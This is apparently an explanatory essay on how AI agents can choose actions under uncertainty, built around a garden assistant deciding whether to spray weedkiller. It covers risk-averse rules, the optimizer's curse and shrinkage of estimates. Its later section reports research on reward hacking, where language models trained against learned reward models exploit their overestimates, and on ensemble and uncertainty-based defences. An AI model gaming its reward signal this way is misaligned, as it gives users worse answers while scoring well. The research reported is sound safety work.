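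Irreversible loss is another reason for caution. An assistant that weeds today can still spray next week, but one that sprays and kills the frogs can't bring them back after learning that its owner loved them. This is a good reason to calculate the mean over whole courses of action, so that the utility of dead frogs includes all the later years without them. A planner that also accounts for what it may learn later will give credit to actions that keep options open. An additional penalty for irreversibility would then count the same loss twice. The penalty is easier to defend as protection against losses that the assistant's utility functions omit.

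A single bad result also matters less if there are many chances to make up for it. If assistants spray 300 gardens, with winds and owners' values independent from one garden to the next, they average about 6.3 points per garden in the worst tenth of cases, more than the 6 from weeding. The company that makes the assistants might be content with this, but about 18 owners would lose frogs they loved and gain nothing from other owners' clean beds.

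### What a cautious rule guards against

A common cautious rule replaces the mean with the conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst stated fraction of cases. In the worst 10% of cases for spraying, a result of −30 takes up six percentage points and a result of 8 takes up the other four. The average is

(0.06 × (−30) + 0.04 × 8) / 0.10 = −14.8.

Weeding still scores 6, so the assistant should weed.

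The older measure, value at risk, uses only the result at the edge of the worst 10%, which is 8 for spraying. It ignores anything worse, so an assistant using it would spray. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) rejects it for this reason, and because finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general.

The score of −14.8 comes from applying the rule to the whole distribution. A designer could instead average over one uncertainty first and apply the rule only to the other, which gives very different scores.

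| What the rule guards against | Possible values of spraying | Average of the worst 10% | Choice between spraying and doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 (0.80), 8 (0.14), −30 (0.06) | −14.8 | Do nothing |
| Not knowing the utility function | 9.6 (0.70), 2 (0.30) | 2 | Spray |
| Not knowing the world model | 10 (0.80), −3.4 (0.20) | −3.4 | Do nothing |

Weeding beats spraying in all three rows. But if the assistant has no hoe, it can only spray or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0. Its choice then depends on which uncertainty the rule covers.

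The last row also assumes two world models. If there is a single model in which one spraying in five drifts by chance, there is no model uncertainty to guard against. Spraying then scores its full mean of 7.32, and the assistant sprays even if it has a hoe.

Designers can also change where they draw the line between world and values. Suppose they describe the outcomes as "dead frogs and a horrified owner" and "dead frogs and an indifferent owner", which makes the owner's feelings part of the world. The assistant's beliefs stay the same, but the score that guards only against an unknown utility function rises from 2 to 7.32, and the score that guards only against an unknown world falls from −3.4 to −14.8. The mean is 7.32 under either description. Sophie's difficulty therefore arises for any rule that guards against only one uncertainty, because someone must first decide which doubts are about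 the world and which are about values.

There can still be good reasons to treat the uncertainties differently. Rigter (2022) observes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that averaging over chance is natural when an agent will carry out the same policy many times, because the luck evens out. Repetition doesn't even out uncertainty about an owner's feelings. If the assistant sprays for her every month, and someone restocks the pond each time, the average result per spraying will approach either 9.6 or 2, depending on her feelings.

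Guarding only against an unknown utility function also respects each owner's attitude to the risk from wind. When the chance of drift is 0.09, every possible owner wants the assistant to spray. The rules for the whole distribution and for world models both score spraying at −2.06, so an assistant that uses either will weed. The rule for utility functions scores spraying at 6.4, so an assistant that uses it will spray.

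But a cautious rule like this one requires a shared zero point as well as a shared unit, whereas comparing means requires only the shared unit. Adding 100 to all of a frog-lover's utilities doesn't affect a comparison of means, but it does change which owner counts as the bad case. Spraying would be worth 102 and weeding 106 to the frog-lover, compared with 9.6 and 6 to the owner who cares little. The worst 10% of cases would then all involve that second owner, so the assistant would switch to spraying. The garden example has a shared zero point only because an overgrown bed is worth 0 in both columns.

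### Minimizing the largest regret

Some cautious rules use no probabilities. One is the minimax regret rule, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best action. The rule finds the largest regret each action could lead to and chooses the action for which this is smallest.

If the assistant considers every combination of wind and owner, its largest regret from weeding is 4, which occurs when the spray would have stayed on the bed. Its largest regret from spraying is 36, which occurs when the spray drifts and the owner loves frogs. The rule therefore picks weeding, and would do so even if only one owner in a million loved frogs.

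In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier apply the rule only to the unknown utility function. They assume that the system knows the probabilities of each action's outcomes and has upper and lower limits on the utilities, but no probabilities for the values between them. The system can quickly find the best action by solving one linear program for each ordered pair of actions. In the garden example, the largest regret is 3.6 for weeding and 4 for spraying.

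Weeding still wins narrowly. Multiplying the frog-lover's utilities by anything less than 0.9 would reverse the choice, so this rule needs a shared unit too. It doesn't need a shared zero point, because a constant added to all of one owner's utilities cancels out of her regrets. The rule ignores probabilities, but it guarantees that weeding loses at most 3.6 points compared with the best action for the assistant's owner, whichever owner it has.

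The choice can also depend on an option that the assistant won't take. Suppose the shed contains a stronger weedkiller, worth 10.5 to an owner who cares little and −10 to one who cares a lot. The largest regret from weeding rises to 4.5, because the first owner could now have had 10.5. The largest regret from spraying stays at 4, and for the stronger weedkiller it is 16, so the assistant now uses the ordinary spray.

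### Trials of cautious rules

Brown and colleagues built a method, BROIL, that guards against not knowing the reward function. It draws sample reward functions from the agent's beliefs, calculates a policy's expected reward under each, and maximizes

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the user chooses. In the garden, with the worst 10% of cases, an assistant using this method would spray if λ were above 0.75. If it could only spray or do nothing, it would spray at any λ, despite the 6% chance of a disaster.

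In one test, an agent had to decide when to replace machine parts. Running an old machine was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and looked at the worst 1% of cases. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced parts, while with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes, at random, in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average reward but greatly improved the bad cases.

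Brown and colleagues' other test used a grid of red and white cells with unknown penalties. The agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells, and then had to find its way from a part of the grid that the demonstration hadn't covered. When it maximized the mean, it took a shortcut through red cells. With λ = 0 and the same beliefs, its route depended on how they measured performance. When they measured it relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red entirely. When they measured it in absolute terms, the agent still cut through a red cell, because white cells might carry high penalties too and the shorter route crossed fewer of them.

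Both versions did better than two earlier methods, on average and in the bad cases. Brown and colleagues judged this by the agent's own beliefs about the rewards, so the test depends on those beliefs being sound. They also warn that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

Rigter's approach accounts for both uncertainty about the world model and chance. It starts from the Bayes-adaptive process, in which the agent's beliefs form part of the state, and maximizes the conditional value at risk of the total reward. The algorithm combines a tree search over possible futures with Bayesian optimization. Because the rule applies to the total reward actually received, it treats low rewards the same way whether they result from an unknown model or from bad luck. If the owner's utility function were also unknown, this rule would give spraying its score of −14.8.

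*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) guards only against uncertainty about the world model. Its agent averages over chance within each model and then applies the conditional value at risk across models. Lin and colleagues tested it on a gambler who bets up to 5 units in each of six rounds, winning twice the stake or losing it. The gambler doesn't know the probability of winning and has only ten past results from which to estimate it. They repeated the test with 100 different sets of past results.

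| Gambler's method (true chance of winning 0.45) | Average gain | Variance of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 60% of models, updated after each bet | 8.82 | 9.92 |
| Single best estimate, never updated | 6.30 | 26.46 |
| Worst case, updated after each bet | 2.38 | 7.02 |
| Worst case over a fixed set of distributions | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The moderately cautious gambler had higher and steadier gains on average than the gambler with the single estimate, but much of the improvement came from learning. In 40 of the 100 trials, the gambler with the single estimate thought the odds were unfavourable and never bet, whereas the cautious gambler began to bet after seeing more results. The comparison didn't include a gambler who updated beliefs and maximized the mean, so we can't tell how much the caution itself contributed. More caution clearly lowered the average gain here, from 8.82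 to 2.38.

The advantage over the single estimate also depended on how many past results the gambler had seen. With 100 instead of ten, the single estimate did slightly better, earning 9.45 against 9.26. When the true chance of winning was 0.55, it earned slightly more even with ten results, though its gains varied much more. On a stock-control problem, the moderately cautious method had an average cost of 81.63, compared with 84.44 for the single estimate and 99.77 for the fixed worst case.

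In a later paper, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how quickly this caution fades. With plenty of data, an agent that uses the conditional value at risk underestimates the true value of a policy by an average amount that grows with its caution and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of observations. Four times as much data halves the underestimate. (Underestimating on purpose can also correct for errors in the estimates themselves, which is a separate reason for doing it.)

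Their theorem covers uncertainty about how the world behaves and assumes the agent knows the rewards. The garden assistant could watch the wind for years and become less cautious about drift while learning nothing about its owner's feelings. If two theories about her predict the same behaviour, watching her can't show which is right, so the assistant will stay just as cautious.

### How cautious rules contradict themselves over time

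Suppose a weather forecast is due at dawn and is equally likely to be good or bad. After a bad forecast, the assistant will weed. After a good one, spraying has a 1 in 200 chance of a result worth −30 and is otherwise worth 10. The assistant ranks its plans by the average over the worst 10% of cases.

The night before, it compares two plans. Weeding whatever the forecast scores 6. If it plans to spray after a good forecast and weed after a bad one, the worst 10% of cases contain a 0.25% chance of −30, and the rest are mornings on which it weeds. That plan scores

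(0.0025 × (−30) + 0.0975 × 6) / 0.10 = 5.1,

so the assistant decides to weed regardless. At dawn the forecast is good. Spraying now scores

(0.005 × (−30) + 0.095 × 10) / 0.10 = 8,

so the assistant sprays. Nothing unexpected has happened, and its rule and its utilities are the same as before. It changed its mind because the mornings with bad forecasts, which filled up the worst 10% the night before, have dropped out of the calculation.

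An assistant that foresees this has a reason to avoid the forecast. It would weed and score 6 without the forecast, but if it saw the forecast it would follow a plan that it currently scores at 5.1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.9 points to avoid seeing it. An assistant that maximizes the mean would want the forecast, since the plan that uses it has a mean of 7.9.

Rules other than conditional value at risk share this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Hammond that agents who don't maximize expected utility must either choose inconsistently over time or base their choices on something besides consequences. For example, if the assistant stuck to the plan it made the night before, it would weed at dawn because of that earlier decision, even though its rule then ranked spraying higher.

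Lin and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying the cautious rule again at each step. The agent works backward from the last decision, treating each decision's score as a result when it scores the one before. In the forecast example, the assistant expects to score 8 after a good forecast and 6 after a bad one. The worst 10% of those scores average 6, the same as always weeding, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the forecast. The drawback is that caution accumulates. Lin and colleagues show that the nested calculation never scores the total outcome higher than a calculation that applies the cautious rule only at the first step.

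### When the agent has no single probability

So far the assistant has had exact probabilities. The 0.2 for drift might come from years of weather records, but the 0.3 for a frog-loving owner could be little more than a guess. Many people would treat these numbers differently. Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment in 1961 that illustrates this. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

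No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first suggests that it is below one third and the second that it is above. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, which is related to independence, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. A defender of the mean can therefore call the choices a mistake. Someone who defends them can reply that the evidence doesn't determine an exact probability, and that acting as if it did ignores information about how little the agent knows.

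We can represent this ignorance with a set of probabilities. Suppose the assistant can say only that the probability of a frog-loving owner lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The expected value of spraying then lies between 8.84 and 5.04, with weeding still at 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rules for such cases:

- Maximize the lowest expected value. Spraying scores 5.04, so the assistant weeds.
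- Take a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. The assistant sprays if the highest has a weight above about 0.25.
- Take a weighted average of the lowest expected value and the one from the best estimate. If that estimate is 0.3, the assistant sprays when it gives the estimate a weight above about 0.42.
- Permit any action that is best under at least one probability in the set. This allows both spraying and weeding, and rules out doing nothing.

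The last of these is Isaac Levi's rule for conflicting values, applied to probabilities. Levi added two steps for choosing among the permitted actions. The agent first keeps the actions that best preserve its other permitted options, then picks the one whose worst possible result is least bad. Weeding leaves the assistant free to spray later, and its worst result is 6 instead of −30, so both steps favour weeding. Levi's rule favours keeping options open regardless of what the agent expects to learn.

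Without such extra steps, permissive rules may offer little guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem for the distant effects of our actions. If the probabilities of those effects are very imprecise and the stakes are large, almost any action will be best under some probability in the set, so the rules will permit almost anything.

Sets of probabilities also arise in the theory of AIXI, the idealized agent that weighs every computable hypothesis. Some of its hypotheses are programs that stop making predictions, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than one. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose treating it as complete ignorance. The agent then has a set of distributions, one for every way of sharing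 out the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate actions with the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility over the set.

If the assistant assigned 0.5 to an owner who cares little, 0.2 to one who cares a lot, and left 0.3 unassigned, the pessimistic calculation would give the 0.3 to the worse case. Spraying would be worth 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.8, and the assistant would weed. If it instead rescaled the 0.5 and 0.2 to add to one, spraying would be worth 7.43, and it would spray.

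Pessimism about the missing probability doesn't always make an agent careful. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can earn 1 point a step from a safe action or 2 from a dangerous one, but each dangerous action has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first step's reward counts for half its value, and each later step's reward counts for half as much as the one before. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the dangerous action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1. If it means ignorance, the worst future the agent considers is 1 point a step forever, since no smaller reward exists. The dangerous action is then worth 4/3, still compared with 1 for the safe one, so the pessimistic agent takes it. Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't justify being pessimistic about it, and they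 suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead.

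## Why the best-looking action is usually overestimated

So far the garden assistant has known the exact average value of each action under its beliefs, which is 7.32 for spraying and 6 for weeding. An agent with millions of hypotheses can only estimate these averages, and some of its estimates will be too high. An overestimated action is more likely to look best, so the action the agent chooses tends to be worth less than it thinks.

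The effect is small in the garden example, where spraying is worth 7.32. Suppose the assistant estimates that value from 100 simulated draws and sprays only if the estimate is above 6. When it sprays, its estimate averages about 7.48, because this average leaves out the estimates that were low by chance. If it compared ten sprays, each worth 7.32, with separate draws for each, the highest estimate would average about 8.7.

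### The optimizer's curse

The name "optimizer's curse" comes from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest case. Three options are all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

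The gap grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

Any unbiased estimates have this problem. The option with the highest estimate is rated at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

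Overestimation is worst when three options are equally good, because no estimate could tell them apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original simulation and gives revised figures for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. When Δ is 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first printed. When Δ is 2, one option is clearly ahead and the analyst picks it 92% of the time, but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.21 on average, not 0.05.

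Errors that the options share do less harm. Suppose two equally good options each look too good or too bad by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the chosen option looks too good 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it looks too good only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero. In the garden, a mistake in the 0.3 probability that the owner loves frogs would move the estimates for all ten sprays together. It wouldn't favour one spray over another, but it could still mislead the assistant about whether to spray or weed.

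*The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast of a decision's value, and that the decision itself may still be the best one available. A comment on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* adds that people who optimize will be disappointed but will still do better, on average, than people who don't.

That defence is sound if all the estimates are equally reliable, but if some are less reliable than others, choosing the highest can be a predictable mistake. Denrell and Liu (2012) showed this, and a reader raises their result in response to *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*. Suppose the assistant knows that weeding is worth exactly 6, and estimates the value of ten new sprays with a standard error of 1. If every spray is truly worth 5, the highest of the ten estimates averages 6.54 and exceeds 6 about 82% of the time. The assistant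 will therefore usually choose a spray, which is worth 1 point less than weeding.

### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. If the prior for an option's true value is normal with mean *m* and variance τ², and the estimate has a normal error with variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

posterior mean = *m* + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − *m*).

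The fraction in brackets determines how far the agent moves from *m* toward the estimate. The agent moves almost all the way if the estimate is precise and hardly at all if it is rough.

Suppose the prior for each option's value has mean 0 and variance 1. The first option has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2, so its error variance is 4 and its posterior mean is 1/5 of the estimate, or 0.6. The second has an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, so its error variance is 0.25 and its posterior mean is 4/5 of the estimate, or 0.8. The agent should choose the second option, even though the first option's estimate is three times as high.

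In the example of the ten sprays, suppose the assistant knows from experience that sprays are worth 5 on average, with a variance of 0.25. The fraction is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and an estimate of 6.54 shrinks to 5.31. A spray would need an estimate above 10 to beat weeding.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why choosing by posterior mean removes the overestimate. An option's posterior mean is the average of what it might truly be worth, given the estimates. This also holds for the option the agent picks, because the estimates alone determine the choice. On average, then, the chosen option is worth what the agent expected. The choices are also at least as good on average as those made from the raw estimates, since the agent always takes the option with the highest posterior mean.

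The guarantee requires the right prior. If the assistant applied a prior variance of 1 to Smith and Winkler's three worthless options, it would halve every estimate. The highest would still average 0.42, because the prior allows for variation in the true values when there is none. Ben-Haim objects that, in practice, an analyst may have no way of knowing these distributions.

The agent can estimate the prior from the options themselves. Suppose ten estimates each have a standard error of 1 and vary no more than those errors alone would explain. The true values are then probably close together, and the agent should shrink the estimates strongly toward their average. Such methods are called hierarchical, and they appear in Smith and Winkler's paper and in a 2007 paper on decision trees that *The optimizer's curse* describes.

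Another answer avoids priors by using two independent estimates of each option. The agent chooses with the first set and forecasts with the second. If a spray won because its first estimate was too high by chance, that error doesn't carry over to the second, so the forecast is unbiased. However, the agent chooses using only part of its data, and it will still favour poorly measured options because the second set corrects only the forecast.

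Ben-Haim's alternative is to set a required value and choose the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most standard errors before the option fell short. If the requirement is 0, the estimate of 3 with standard error 2 can be wrong by 1.5 standard errors and the estimate of 1 with standard error 0.5 can be wrong by 2, so the second option wins. If the requirement is 0.5, the margins are 1.25 and 1, so the first wins. This method needs no prior, but someone has to choose the requirement.

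### Ranking actions by a lower bound

A more drastic proposal is that a value learner like Dewey's should rank actions by a lower confidence bound, a value that each action will very probably exceed, instead of by their mean value. The bound would also become stricter as the number of options grows.

Human values are complicated, so a utility function that is slightly wrong about familiar outcomes may be very wrong about strange ones. An agent that searches through a huge number of plans will tend to find the outcomes that its utility functions overrate most. If it learns from each bad outcome and then searches again, it will tend to find another overrated one, and some of these mistakes may be irreversible. An agent that chooses plans by a lower bound on their utility will instead stay close to situations it understands and investigate before it goes further.

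The number of options determines how much to subtract. Among 40 estimates with independent normal errors, about one will be too high by two standard errors or more, so the agent subtracts two standard errors from each. For 200,000 options, the proposal subtracts five, on the reasoning that about two of the estimates would be off by at least that much in either direction. The expected number of such errors is actually about 0.1. About two estimates would be off by 4.4 standard errors or more, so by the proposal's reasoning the agent should subtract about 4.4.

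The agent doesn't have to count options that are clearly worse than the leader even after allowing for error, because they can't win by luck. Options whose errors have the same cause count as fewer separate options. If all ten sprays depend on the same doubtful probability, they count as one option for that source of error.

In an example meant to support the proposal, action A is almost certain to be worth 1. Action B is worth 10,000,002 on a hypothesis with probability 99%, and −1,000,000,000 on a hypothesis with probability 1%. The example gives B's mean as about 1.98, so an agent that maximizes the mean would take the gamble. But the mean is actually

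0.99 × 10,000,002 − 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = −99,998.

An agent that maximizes the mean would choose A without needing a bound. For B's mean to be 1.98, its good result has to be worth about 10,101,012.

The corrected example is more persuasive because B's mean is now about 1 point above A's, and adding one-billionth to the disaster's probability would remove that advantage. No agent knows a probability that precisely. With any bound stricter than 99%, B scores −1,000,000,000, so the agent chooses A.

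### When the mean needs correcting

However, not knowing a probability precisely doesn't make the mean too high. Suppose the agent thinks B's chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The overall chance is still 1%, and B's mean is still 1.98. The agent might prefer A out of caution, such as the kind expressed by conditional value at risk, but it would not be correcting an overestimate.

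The same is true of any exact posterior mean, by the argument in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*. If the assistant's prior is right and it calculated 7.32 exactly, spraying is worth 7.32 on average, whether it beat one alternative or 200,000. An agent needs to correct its estimate only if it calculated its posterior inaccurately or started from the wrong assumptions.

The optimizer's curse depends on the standard error of an action's estimated mean result, which is easy to confuse with the spread of its possible results. The possible results of spraying have a standard deviation of about 9.5, while the estimate of their mean has a standard error of 0.95 after 100 draws and 0.095 after 10,000. If the assistant takes 10,000 draws and subtracts two standard errors, spraying scores about 7.1 and the assistant sprays. If it subtracts two standard deviations instead, spraying scores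 about −11.6 and it weeds. The two-action example also uses the spread of results across hypotheses, so it supports risk aversion rather than a correction for the curse. A refinement of the proposal uses the error in the hypotheses' own probabilities, which is closer to what correcting for the curse requires.

More computation can make the sampling error as small as needed, but it won't fix a badly chosen prior or a utility function that assigns the wrong values to strange outcomes. Some people call doubts about such errors Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and say they can't be expressed as probabilities.

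There is a good case against treating such doubts as a separate kind of uncertainty. A limited agent can set aside some probability for things it hasn't thought of. If it expects surprises to make spraying worse on balance, it can lower its estimate. If it has no idea whether they will make spraying better or worse, it can leave the estimate alone and expect to revise it later. It has to act, and its choice will imply some probability whether or not it has stated one.

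Having many options is not in itself a reason for an agent to stop maximizing the mean. Defenders of the lower bound accept maximizing the mean for a single yes-or-no bet, but argue that with many options the agent will tend to choose the ones it has most overestimated. They are right that the agent needs to know how reliable its estimates are, but it can use that information to shrink the estimates and then maximize the mean as before.

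The agent also needs some way to find out that its posterior is wrong. The obvious test is calibration. If actions that the assistant rated at 8 have turned out to be worth 7 on average, it should treat its next 8 as a 7. Bayes' rule alone doesn't ensure calibration, because an agent whose hypotheses are all false can keep erring in the same direction. Testing calibration requires a record of similar cases, which is missing for the extreme estimates that large searches select. It also requires the true results, and the assistant may never learn what its owner thought of the dead frogs.

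If the agent has a usable prior, shrinking its estimates can lead to a different choice than subtracting from them. The options below have estimates of the kind discussed above, with the same prior of mean 0 and variance 1.

| Estimate | Standard error | Posterior mean | Estimate minus one error | Estimate minus two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
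| −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −2 |
| −1.5 | 2 | −0.3 | −3.5 | −5.5 |

Shrinking favours the second option over the first regardless of what else is available. Subtracting favours the first until the penalty exceeds 1.33 errors, which by the proposal's reasoning happens at about eleven options. Adding nine similar options could therefore reverse the agent's preference between these two, even though the agent has learned nothing new about either.

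Shrinking and subtracting differ more deeply if only the last two options are available. Shrinking raises both estimates, and raises the rougher one more, because a rough bad estimate is weak evidence that an option is bad. Subtracting to get a lower bound reduces both estimates, and reduces the rougher one more. It therefore always penalizes unfamiliar options, while shrinking penalizes them only if the prior justifies it. Neither method changes the ranking when the options have equal standard errors and share a prior.

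A designer might still choose the bound because it doesn't need a prior, and because a value learner's worst errors could do far more harm than its missed opportunities. Shrinking can also lead to very cautious choices if the prior is pessimistic. A designer who believes that most untried plans for a garden would harm it can give those plans a low prior mean, so that a rough estimate isn't enough to recommend one.

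### Evidence from learned reward models

Language models provide a large-scale test of the problem. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to choose among a language model's answers or to train that model further. Each score is an estimate, and searching for high scores selects the overestimates. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) credits Leo Gao and colleagues with establishing the pattern in 2023. As training continued, the reward model's scores diverged from those of a stronger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

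*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this effect on problems with definite right answers. A small language model generated up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model picked one. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers.

Random errors like those in Smith and Winkler's case would not have caused that fall. If all the scores had normally distributed errors with the same spread, a higher score would still indicate a better answer on average, so considering more answers would still improve the choice on average. The reward model must have made larger or more systematic errors on the unusual answers that only a long search finds.

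Yu and colleagues therefore penalized unusual answers. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K problems. If this network predicted an answer's features badly, they treated the answer as unfamiliar and subtracted a penalty from its score. They also tried ranking answers by the penalty alone. The table gives the best accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

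| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K and roughly half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. But on the two tests for which the second network had no training examples, the assistant would have done better to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer. So the penalty worked partly by limiting the influence of a poor reward model rather than by correcting the scores of a good one. In a separate comparison on GSM8K with 512 answers, raising the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy from 72.5% to 81.0%.

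Overestimates can do more damage during training, because a single bad score affects how the system treats other answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scored 8, and a long one full of buzzwords scored 20. The training method compares each score with the average for its group of four answers, which was 9, so it slightly discouraged the good answer (−0.15) and strongly encouraged the bad one (+1.66). Pan and colleagues train the reward model to give a range for each score, check the ranges against held-out data, and give less weight to answers with wide ranges. They report less reward hacking on three datasets. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty about rewards into training, estimating it with several reward models or by prompting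 a language model.

### Averaging several reward models

The older defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answers. Thomas Coste and colleagues, whose work Hahami and colleagues summarize, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are more pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but that the models in an ensemble could share the same faults.

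Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate one formula. If *r* is the uncertain reward and β is a positive number, the cautious reward is

−β × log(average of exp(−*r*/β)).

When β is very large this is the mean, and when β is close to zero it is the lowest score. If the uncertainty is normal, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

The variance rule can be very inaccurate when the scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 10 and two score it 0, so the mean is 8 and the variance is 16. With β = 10, the full formula gives 7.0 and the variance rule gives 7.2. With β = 0.5, the full formula gives 0.8, but the variance rule gives −8, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

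The formula subtracts something even when the distribution of rewards is exactly right, so it is a form of caution, not a correction for the optimizer's curse. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the opposite signs, which raises the reward for uncertain answers. In either version, the measured spread is useful only if it reflects how wrong the reward models are. With five models, the variance estimate alone is typically off by about 71%.

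Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. If *J* reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is the same as for

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1) × ρ)

independent models. In one of their tests, four models counted as only about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would count as 1.8.

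There is also a proven limit on how much the winning answer's score overstates its quality on average. If *v* is the variance of the ensemble's error (strictly, a number that also limits how likely extreme errors are), the average overstatement among *K* answers is at most √(2*v* × log *K*), plus any error common to all the answers. Going from 32 answers to 512 raises the square-root term by only about a third. Reducing *v* lowers that term, provided that *v* accounts for errors on unusual answers.

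Afrin and Shihab then tested five reward models on GSM8K, with 32 answers per problem from a very small language model that was right 3% of the time. Averaging the five models' scores reduced overestimation more than it improved the choice of answer. Compared with single reward models, the average cut the overestimate of the winning answer by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1, and raised the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points.

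Pessimism added almost nothing in this test. At least one correct answer was available for 44 of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the plain mean gave a correct answer on 12 of those 44, while choosing by the lowest score or with a penalty for disagreement gave 13 each. Using only the reward model that had done best on other problems gave 9. A difference of one problem in 120 is too small to show which rule is better, and none of the six methods differed reliably from the plain mean in how often it led to a correct answer.

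Training experiments don't clearly favour disagreement penalties either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use a single reward model and ask how much its final layer would have to change to move an answer from above average to below average, or the reverse. They give less weight to answers that a small change would switch. In most of their settings, a gold reward model rated this method's results above those of an ensemble with a variance penalty.

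None of the combining rules can correct an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such an error from the scores alone. If every model overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and the models were right. The models agree, so a penalty for disagreement subtracts nothing. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a person who reads it.

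Reward models can share faults that come from the way people give feedback. Van Roy describes an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People prefer clips that show progress toward the key, so the learned reward function treated the top of the ladder as valuable in itself, and the agent stopped there. More reward models trained on the same choices would probably share this error. Van Roy suggests changing the model of how people choose so that it scores a clip by the rewards earned in it plus the value of the position where it ends.

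## Deciding whether to ask before acting

The garden assistant can also look for outside evidence. Before it picks up the sprayer, it can ask its owner how she feels about the frogs, or look at the weathervane. Both take time, so it has to decide whether the evidence is worth the delay.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected value of the best choice rises if the agent gets an answer before choosing. For a question with possible answers *r*, it is

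Σ Pr(*r*) × [highest EV(*a*) given *r*] − [highest EV(*a*) now], summed over the answers.

With no more information the assistant sprays, which is worth 7.32. The table shows what it gains from learning each unknown for certain.

| What it learns first | What it then does | Expected value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
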